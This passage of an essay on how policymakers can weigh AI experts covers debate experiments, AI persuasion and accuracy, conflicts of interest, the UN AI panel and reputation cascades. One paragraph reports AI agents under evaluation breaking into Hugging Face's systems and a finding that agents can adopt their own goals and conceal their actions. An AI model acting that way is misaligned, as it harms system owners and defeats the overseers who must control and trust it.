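| Consequential | What happens if people act on this reading of the score? | They might restrict a harmless model, or trust a dangerous one because it scored badly. |

The score is therefore some evidence of scientific knowledge, which a person making a weapon would need, but it leaves most of the claim untested. Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues judge that GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, but gives little support to claims about general reasoning. The same questions apply to reassuring claims. If a company says its model is safe because it refused all 500 dangerous requests in a test, a policymaker should ask who wrote the requests and whether anyone tried to get around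 the refusals.

A claim that fails these checks may still be true. In their September 2025 guide, Salaudeen and colleagues warned that success on Mathematical Olympiad problems did not show that AI had reached expert-level mathematical reasoning. A year later, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The warning about the evidence was reasonable, but a policymaker who took it to mean that AI was far from expert-level mathematics would have been badly wrong.

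### Hearing both sides

Researchers studying how people might supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves have run several experiments that resemble Goldman's problem. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who lacks the relevant knowledge chooses between them. For comparison, other participants hear from a single AI adviser, which the researchers assign to argue for the right answer about half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The table shows how often people were right before and after getting advice.

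| Experiment | Questions | Two sides | One adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | A story the judges couldn't read | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The large early gain reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was partly due to the set-up. (The paper's 60% figure comes from a separate test without advice.) The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The researchers told the judges to trust only the marked quotations, so the program in effect checked the sources for them.

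Later experiments used harder conditions and found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom doubted mainstream views on COVID-19. Debate improved the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Those who heard two sides had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231. Those who heard one side had a score of 0.335, worse than if they had always said 50%.

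*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate without discussing it as a group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. But there were only about 90 people in this condition, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Including people who read a debate and then discussed it as a group gives 61.3%, which is clearly better than a coin toss. The group discussion itself did not make people more accurate.

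Whether hearing two opposing advisers is better than hearing one depends on how often the one is right. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who heard a single adviser were right in 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. At those rates, a single adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time for its listeners to do as well as people who heard the debate. The same threshold applies to someone who believes everything the adviser says. A minister with good evidence that an adviser is right more often than that may gain little from hearing an opponent, but nobody can show such a record for predictions of catastrophe over decades.

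Debate also helps less when the subject is hard. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) gave students maths problems with two possible answers. The students gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. Before each problem, two other participants saw the solution and advised the students. One adviser earned money when the students were right and the other when they were wrong, and the students didn't know which was which.

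In an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, the less skilled half of the listeners earned 9 cents a problem on their own, 7 cents when each adviser only named an answer, and 27 cents when the advisers also exchanged reasons. But reasons did not help on the hard problems, where listeners of all skill levels averaged 13 cents with answers alone and 12 cents with reasons. The researchers suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow or that the advisers just accused each other of lying. Fining advisers $1 for a lie raised average earnings on hard problems to 36 cents. A legislature could punish false statements about tests that a company has already run, but it cannot tell whether a prediction about 2050 is false.

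A larger gap in ability between judge and debaters may make the judge's verdicts less reliable. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues found that debate worked best of several methods for supervising AI systems, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Style can sway people even when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit common biases, for example by adding length or jargon. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least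 one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

The largest study of AI persuasion found that methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models set up to change their minds. The researchers measured participants' opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversations, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

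Of the eight instructions given to the models, the most effective was to give plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But it also reduced accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the models averaged 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

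The number of claims seems to have persuaded people, and the models made more errors when they made more claims, so the false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have different error rates. Even so, a long list of facts is a poor reason to trust an adviser until someone has checked some of them.

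A persuasive expert may be more likely to mislead policymakers when advising alone than when debating someone equally persuasive. Khan and colleagues used AI judges to test advisers of varying persuasive skill. As lone advisers became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. When two equally skilled advisers debated, the judges became more accurate as the advisers became more persuasive. A committee that pairs a practised speaker with a hesitant specialist therefore loses some of the protection that debate provides.

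### Machine-written briefs

A detailed brief that answers every objection used to be evidence that its author had knowledge or had at least done a lot of work. AI has made such briefs easy to produce. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a program that won 17 of 20 simulated policy debates against cases written by people. The judge was another AI model, so the result doesn't show that the program would persuade a legislator. But the judge often praised the program's dense evidence and line-by-line rebuttals, which are much like the signs of expertise in Goldman's example.

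Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of reliable advisers and 40% of unreliable ones could once produce a brief like this, a likelihood ratio of 2. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the ratio falls to 1.06, and the brief is almost no evidence that its sender is reliable. Answering a rival's questions without notes remains harder to fake, although AI can help people rehearse for that too.

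Checking sources is still useful, and it is more necessary now that AI can invent them, as some official papers have already shown. Staff can check a random sample instead of every claim. Suppose 5% of the claims in a careful brief are wrong, and 30% of those in a careless one. If an official checks five claims at random, the careful brief will pass without an error 77% of the time and the careless one 17%, so the careful brief is about 4.6 times as likely to pass. With ten claims, it is about 21 times as likely. But even the careful brief would have at least one error among the ten 40% of the time, so a single mistake shouldn't disqualify its author.

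The official has to choose which claims to check, since an adviser would pick the safest ones. AI can speed up the work by finding the relevant passage in each source, but a person should read it. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for deciding what to examine first, but not for accusing a witness of misleading a committee.

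## Independence from interests and from each other

Advisers can be independent in two senses. An adviser has independence of interest if she has no money, career or loyalty at stake in her advice. She has independence of source if she reached her view without copying the other advisers or relying on the same evidence. A brief can pass every check of its sources even if its writer gains when the reader believes it, and ten briefs can pass even if they all repeat the same company's test.

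An adviser can be independent of interests without being independent of other sources, and the reverse. Suppose a committee asks whether a new AI model can find flaws in banking software. A retired professor with no ties to any company says that it can't, based on the developer's safety report. She has nothing to gain, but she adds nothing to the report. An engineer at the developer has spent a month trying the model on a copy of a bank's systems, which nobody else has done. His evidence is new, but he owns shares in the company. If the committee asks only about shares, it will prefer the professor and may never hear about the engineer's test.

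### What ten advisers are worth

Advisers who share sources tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their opinions doesn't remove a mistake they all make. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of advisers whose errors are unrelated:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

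If each adviser's average squared error is v, averaging the estimates of n advisers reduces it to v ÷ n when their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors of any two advisers have correlation r, it falls only to v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 independent advisers (10 ÷ 5.5), and a hundred are as informative as 1.98. Two advisers with unrelated errors would be better than any number of advisers with this correlation.

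DellaVigna and Pope's experiment gives a rough idea of how strongly experts' errors can be correlated. Averaging the forecasts of 208 academics cut the error only from 8% to 5%. If their errors had been unrelated, averaging just (8 ÷ 5)², or about 2.6, forecasts would have achieved the same improvement. Their errors therefore had a correlation of about 0.4, even though the academics made their forecasts separately. They had read much of the same research and presumably shared some of its assumptions.

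The correlation that matters is between the advisers' errors, not their opinions. Ten engineers may agree that a bridge is safe simply because it is. Someone has to know the right answers to measure this correlation. When nobody knows them, a policymaker has to estimate it from how the advisers reached their views.

### When followers count

Goldman argues that agreement from an expert's followers can add no evidence for the expert's view. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru gains no further reason to accept his view by hearing the disciples, even though each disciple is just as reliable as the guru.

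Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Suppose an adviser, X, accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so his acceptance of a claim has a ratio of 4. If a second adviser, Y, agrees with him, the novice should multiply that 4 by a second ratio:

P(Y agrees | X accepts a true claim) ÷ P(Y agrees | X accepts a false claim)

If Y is a disciple who always agrees with X, the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 4. The total also stays at 4 if Y agrees only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. But if Y examines X's reasons and agrees with 90% of X's correct views and 60% of the mistaken ones, the second ratio is 1.5 and the total rises to 6. If Y is as skilled as X and works from entirely separate evidence, the total is 16.

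A second expert's opinion can add something to the first's in two ways. The second expert may work without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second may start from the first expert's reasons, think of objections that the first missed, and agree only after answering them. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same person. He also concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

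Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of "going by the numbers", which means siding with the larger group of experts.

Followers can provide evidence because a novice often doesn't know how good the leader is, and the followers may have chosen him well. Suppose half the possible leaders are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. A novice who knows nothing else should give any one of them a 70% chance of being right. If people who know the field are three times as likely to follow one of the better leaders, one such follower raises that chance to 80%, and a second who chose separately raises it to 86%. This is consistent with Goldman's algebra, because these followers are more likely to agree with a leader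 who is right. But it shows that a novice can't dismiss people merely because they follow someone.

A thousand people who joined because the leader was already popular would add no evidence that the leader is right. Coady draws here on economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Only the first few choices in a cascade are informative. An official who hears that many researchers share an eminent scientist's view of AI should therefore ask some of them when they adopted it and what they checked for themselves.

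### Tracing reports to a common source

A staff member can learn much of this from the documents. Tracing one claim at a time works best, because two reports may share a source for one claim but have separate evidence for another.

1. Write down, in one sentence, the claim on which the decision depends.
2. In each report, find the source for that claim, then that source's own source, until the trail reaches someone who ran a test, collected data or made a judgement.
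3. Record who did that work, who paid for it, and whether later authors checked it or only repeated it.
4. Group the reports by where their trails end, and count the groups.

For example, a ministry might receive five reports that AI has made cyberattacks on hospitals easier. The reports in this table are invented.

| Report | Source it cites | Where the trail ends |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Newspaper article | A company's test |
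| Parliamentary briefing | The think tank | The same test |
| Consultancy | The company | The same test |
| University team | The company's raw data | The same test, which the team reanalysed |
| Hospital association | Members' incident reports | Attacks on 40 hospitals |

The five reports contain two bodies of evidence. The university team's findings deserve some extra weight because the team could have caught a mistake in the company's analysis, though not errors in how the company recorded the data.

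Shared mistakes are another clue that reports aren't independent. If two reports give the same wrong date or misquote a figure in the same way, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Even if two reports don't cite each other, that doesn't prove their authors worked separately, since they may have talked at conferences or drafted their reports with the same AI model.

Marshall did this informally when he looked at whom the RAND report cited. To judge how much weight to give RAND's agreement with those sources, he would also have needed to know whether RAND's researchers had tested the sources' arguments or merely adopted them.

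### How funding shifts findings

Goldman holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about her rival, and no other reason to prefer either, he should trust the rival more. Information about experts' interests is also among the easiest for a novice to get.

A 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a larger review of drug and device research, found that company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

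Neither result shows that the companies' researchers were dishonest. A company may pay mainly for studies of products it already expects to do well, or choose a weak rival product for comparison. Unfavourable results may also go unpublished. But in any of these cases, a minister who reads only the published studies will get too favourable a picture. Sponsors may be able to influence assessments of AI risk even more than drug trials, because assessors have more freedom to choose what to measure.

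A known interest also changes how much a listener can learn from each possible answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's own evaluators call 95% of safe models safe, but also 80% of dangerous ones. Their reassurance is only about 1.2 times as likely when a model is safe as when it is dangerous. They warn about 5% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so a warning is four times as likely when a model is dangerous. People who speak against their own interest are therefore worth hearing. With AI it can be hard to tell when they are doing so, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful may also impress investors or help to justify rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

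### Why disclosure can backfire

The usual remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking participants to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. Participants saw the jar briefly from a distance and got help from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers were paid more if the guesses were accurate, and others if the guesses were high. Those paid more for high guesses inflated their advice, and they inflated it further when participants were told about the reward. Participants who were told discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they ended up worse off than those who weren't told.

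Suppose an adviser exaggerates a figure by 10 when nobody knows of her interest, and the listener subtracts nothing. After she discloses the interest, she exaggerates by 20 and the listener subtracts 6, so the listener's error grows from 10 to 14. The adviser may exaggerate more because she expects people to discount what she says, or because she feels she has given fair warning.

Later experiments suggest that how people learn about an interest matters. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosure made people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would have looked like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the interest, or when people could decide in private. This is a reason for legislative staff to collect information on witnesses' interests and brief members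 before a hearing, instead of having each witness announce them at the start.

Disclosure can also work by changing what advisers do beforehand. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Many AI researchers could avoid a conflict by refusing a consulting fee, but an engineer at an AI company can't as easily give up her salary.

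### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

A dispute over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI involves both kinds of independence. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 to summarise research on AI for all governments. According to the UN's FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

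From the start, states fought over the independence of the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that big technology companies should not influence the panel. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

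The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine abstained. Its delegate raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

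The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. An earlier UN draft (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text drops those words, which arguably gives candidates more room to decide that a tie doesn't count. Donations to the panel must be public, but the resolution doesn't require the same of members' declarations, so the UN can receive and assess them privately.

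On 1 July 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report, which it called the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the claim of independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but gave no amounts or conditions for the funding and no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity.

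They also complained that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do, without explaining how it corrected for this. The panel itself had warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The critics added that it gave catastrophic risk more space than the harms of existing systems without explaining how it had ranked them. They also objected that it presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. A reader therefore can't tell whether 40 people reached similar conclusions separately or a few persuaded the rest. If the members' errors had a correlation of just 0.2, their 40 judgments would together provide about as much information as those of 4.5 independent experts.

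Tucker and colleagues compared the panel with three other scientific bodies.

| Body | How it treats members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's disclosure form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
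| UN panel on AI | Requires disclosure, but its founding resolution does not require publication |

The European agency's system lets journalists and rival scientists look for ties that officials missed. The climate panel's confidential system may help it recruit people who value their privacy, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The UN says that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the AI panel's findings, which gives the panel's members more freedom from states.

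Tucker and colleagues asked the AI panel to publish full declarations of interests, its methods, records of its deliberations and its members' disagreements. Because disclosure alone would not be enough, they also wanted a committee that could exclude members from work they have a stake in, pooled funding that no single donor controls, and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The experiments on disclosure support excluding members, since readers then don't have to guess how much to discount a conflicted member's advice.

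On 21 September 2026, the panel published a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises the brief, in which the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

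That acknowledgement matters because the UN had offered its disclosure rules as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality. But such ties are hard to interpret. A donor who funds a scientist's institute and has also financed an AI company has less power over the scientist than an employer would. It is also unclear whether the donor would want her to favor strict rules, which might reduce the company's value or protect it from competitors. The September brief was unflattering to OpenAI, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reports that the panel also warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. The ties could still have had a subtler influence on which topics the panel chose. To judge that, a policymaker would need to know which members had the ties, how much money was involved, and which parts of the text those members wrote.

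### Interests on every side

The panel's critics have interests too, and Tucker and colleagues disclosed theirs. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The site that published their article, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, so the critique appeared in an outlet with a funder in common with the panel. Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to advise a government has something at stake:

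- Company staff have salaries, shares and colleagues to protect. Those who resign may give these up, but a dramatic resignation can also win them an audience or a new career.
- Researchers who depend on philanthropy need donors to keep believing that the danger is serious. They may also need AI companies to prosper. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. One recipient of such philanthropy is Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident.
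- Critics of the focus on catastrophe often have research programmes of their own, which would gain attention and grants if governments worried more about present harms.
- States want rules that suit their own companies and weaken their rivals. The American delegate told the General Assembly that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, while China urged the panel to help countries build up their AI capacity.

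Most potential advisers have some interest in the answer, so it makes more sense for a policymaker to ask how large each interest is and which answer it favours than to discount everyone who has one. A personal shareholding is usually easier to detect than a bias shared by a whole field. Goldman warns that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. If everyone in a field does this, their agreement will look like confirmation. The warning applies equally to people who study AI catastrophe and people who study AI's present harms.

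### When the people with a stake know most

Cases are hardest when the adviser with the most to gain also has the best information. Only a company's staff may know how it trained a model or what happened in a failed test. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels include such private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, but each aim makes the other harder to achieve. Insiders can still be useful forecasters despite their interest in success. By Todd's count, company leaders had predicted the speed of AI progress better than most outsiders.

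Whether to prefer insiders depends partly on how many good outsiders are available. Suppose a regulator wants to know what percentage of attempts to misuse a model will succeed. An insider's estimate is 10 points too low on average because of her interest, with a typical random error of 5 points. An outsider has no such bias but less information, so his typical random error is 20 points. An adviser's average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the random error:

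| Advisers | Calculation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 10² + 5² | 125 |
| One outsider | 20² | 400 |
| Ten insiders | 10² + 5² ÷ 10 | 102.5 |
| Ten outsiders | 20² ÷ 10 | 40 |

One insider is much better than one outsider, despite her bias. But consulting more insiders hardly helps, because they have the same interest and therefore make the same error. In this example, four outsiders are better than any number of insiders, provided that the outsiders' errors are unrelated. If all four rely on the company's published figures, they will share its bias and lose their advantage.

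The regulator can improve on both by separating the insider's information from her judgement. The regulator can ask the company's engineers for test records and for answers to factual questions, with penalties for lying, then have several outside teams estimate the risk separately. The engineers can point out factual errors in the drafts without deciding the conclusions. At the UN, companies can give their opinions through a separate commission on AI. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening it, with the head of Salesforce as a co-chair and the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. The scientific panel could take evidence from such people without letting their employees help write its assessments of their own companies.

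## How prestige builds on itself

Advisers can copy one another, and so can the bodies that appoint them. A ministry looking for an AI adviser will naturally look at who already advises other governments. This saves work, and the other governments may have chosen well. But if they also relied on earlier appointments, a long list of posts may be based on very little evidence about the person who holds them.

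### A cascade among committees

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that information cascades can start even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new habit. It applies equally well to committees that decide in turn whether to appoint a particular adviser.

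Suppose half of all candidates are reliable. Each committee studies the candidate in private and forms a good or bad impression, which is right 70% of the time. It can see earlier committees' decisions but not their impressions.

1. The first committee has only its own impression, so it follows that.
2. The second committee can work out the first one's impression from its decision. If its own impression is the same, it makes the same decision. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
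3. If both committees appointed the candidate, the third appoints her too, even if its own impression is bad. Two appointments in a row happen to 59.5% of reliable candidates and 19.5% of unreliable ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. One bad impression has a ratio of only 2.3 the other way.
4. The fourth committee knows that the third would have appointed her whatever it thought, so it learns nothing from the third appointment. It faces the same choice as the third did and also appoints her, as does every later committee.

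Two rejections in a row start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two committees disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third committee decides as if it were the first. The table shows how soon a cascade starts.

| Committees so far | Settled on the right decision | Settled on the wrong one | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
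| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

If p is the chance that a committee's own impression is right, the chance that the sequence ends up wrong is

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

A single committee would be wrong 30% of the time, and an endless series of committees does only slightly better. If eleven committees decided separately and a minister followed the majority, she would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Even if committees were more careful and their impressions were right 90% of the time, a cascade would still go wrong in 6% of cases, compared with 0.03% for the majority of eleven.

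So for a novice, five appointments in a cascade are no better evidence than two. The likelihood ratio is about 3 in both cases, compared with about 69 for five independent appointments.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that a slightly better-informed person can have a lot of influence by going first. Suppose everyone knows that the first committee is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. The second committee will now follow the first instead of tossing a coin, and so will all the rest. The whole series is then wrong 29% of the time, so a small improvement in the first committee makes the overall result worse.

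Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If someone published one unfavourable finding about the candidate, even one no more reliable than a single committee's impression, the next committee would have reason to use its own evidence again. Committees could also avoid the problem by publishing their findings as well as their decisions, so that later committees could combine the evidence.

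Real committees often talk to each other, and copying isn't always harmful. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that learning from other people's choices can also combine information efficiently. But officials may have a motive to copy that the model leaves out. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that a manager may imitate others to protect their own reputation for ability. Similarly, an official whose adviser turns out badly is in less trouble if five other governments had chosen the same person.

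### Copying, cumulative advantage and merit

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described another way recognition grows, which he called the Matthew effect after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that promises more to those who already have. As *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* explains, one cause is that researchers often choose what to read by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit get unequal attention. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares the process to compound interest, because a small early advantage brings opportunities that lead to larger advantages.

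Unlike a cascade, which changes only what people believe about an adviser, the Matthew effect can also change what she is able to do. A prize may bring her money, assistants and invitations, which help her produce more work and win more prizes. One public failure can end a cascade, but it does not take away a professor's large laboratory.

A long list of honours may also be deserved. If an adviser does excellent work, committees that judge her separately tend to agree. Committees that don't copy one another can also agree because they have all seen the same CV, much as the strangers in Burgman and colleagues' workshops had all heard the same introductions.

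These explanations can all be partly true of one person, and a novice can't tell them apart by reading that person's CV. Researchers can separate them better if they find a way to hold quality constant while reputation varies.

### Songs, grants and a Nobel laureate's name

It is hard to tell how much of anyone's success was luck, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running several histories side by side. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. They divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own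 download counts starting at zero.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who chose alone. A song's success also varied more from one world to another than chance differences between listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them at random.

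Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see download counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If advisers' reputations work this way, a famous adviser is unlikely to be among the worst in her field, but she may be no better than many little-known colleagues.

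Reputation could be a more reliable guide to advisers than to songs, because a ministry has more reason to check someone before appointing them than a teenager has to check a song before downloading it. But the researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in their experiment. AI experts have publicists and profiles in the press, which could make their reputations less reliable.

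Reputations can recover even when they start out as the reverse of the truth. In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the popularity ranking so that listeners saw unpopular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually climbed back up.

Research grants allow a similar comparison in real careers, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off have almost the same scores. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) followed early-career researchers who had applied to a Dutch funding programme. The narrow winners later received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives two reasons: the winners had more resources to put into further applications, and some losers stopped competing. So reviewers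 favouring past winners explains at most part of the gap.

Since the two groups started out about equally good, the later difference in funding was poor evidence that the winners had been better researchers. The money might still have improved their work, but there is little evidence that it did. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that in Britain, winners of early grants raised more money afterwards but did not otherwise differ from losers in their academic output. The exception was women, whose citations and influence grew more if they had won. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that among applicants for American health-research grants, narrow losers who persevered later did better work than narrow winners. This may be partly because the less determined losers had left.

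Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how a famous author's name affects experts' judgment of a paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, had written a paper with Sabiou Inoua, a former PhD student with 42 citations. *Pandora's Box* reports that the researchers asked 3,300 people to review it for a journal, naming only Smith, only Inoua or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's.

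People who agree to review a laureate's paper may already admire him. To account for this, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned one of the three versions to each reviewer who had accepted without seeing a name. Among those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

The paper was the same in every case, so the gap of 42 percentage points came from the name on it. The reviewers may have been reasonable, since they couldn't check everything and a laureate's paper is probably sound more often than a beginner's. But a policymaker who treats the good reviews as new evidence, on top of Smith's Nobel Prize, will count the prize twice. This also weakens the case for asking eminent scientists about one another, unless they have judged some work without knowing whose it was.

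The effect is probably smaller when the name is less famous. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that researchers favour prestigious institutions or countries when judging short summaries of papers. But names seem to matter in computer science, where most AI researchers publish. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences, and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see authors' names. Conferences choose their own rules, so those that show names may also differ in other ways that affect newcomers.

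### Fame and accuracy

Prestige among colleagues is different from public fame, which may be the worse guide to an expert's reliability. Before the forecasting tournaments, Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He later said, more bluntly, that more famous experts were less accurate.

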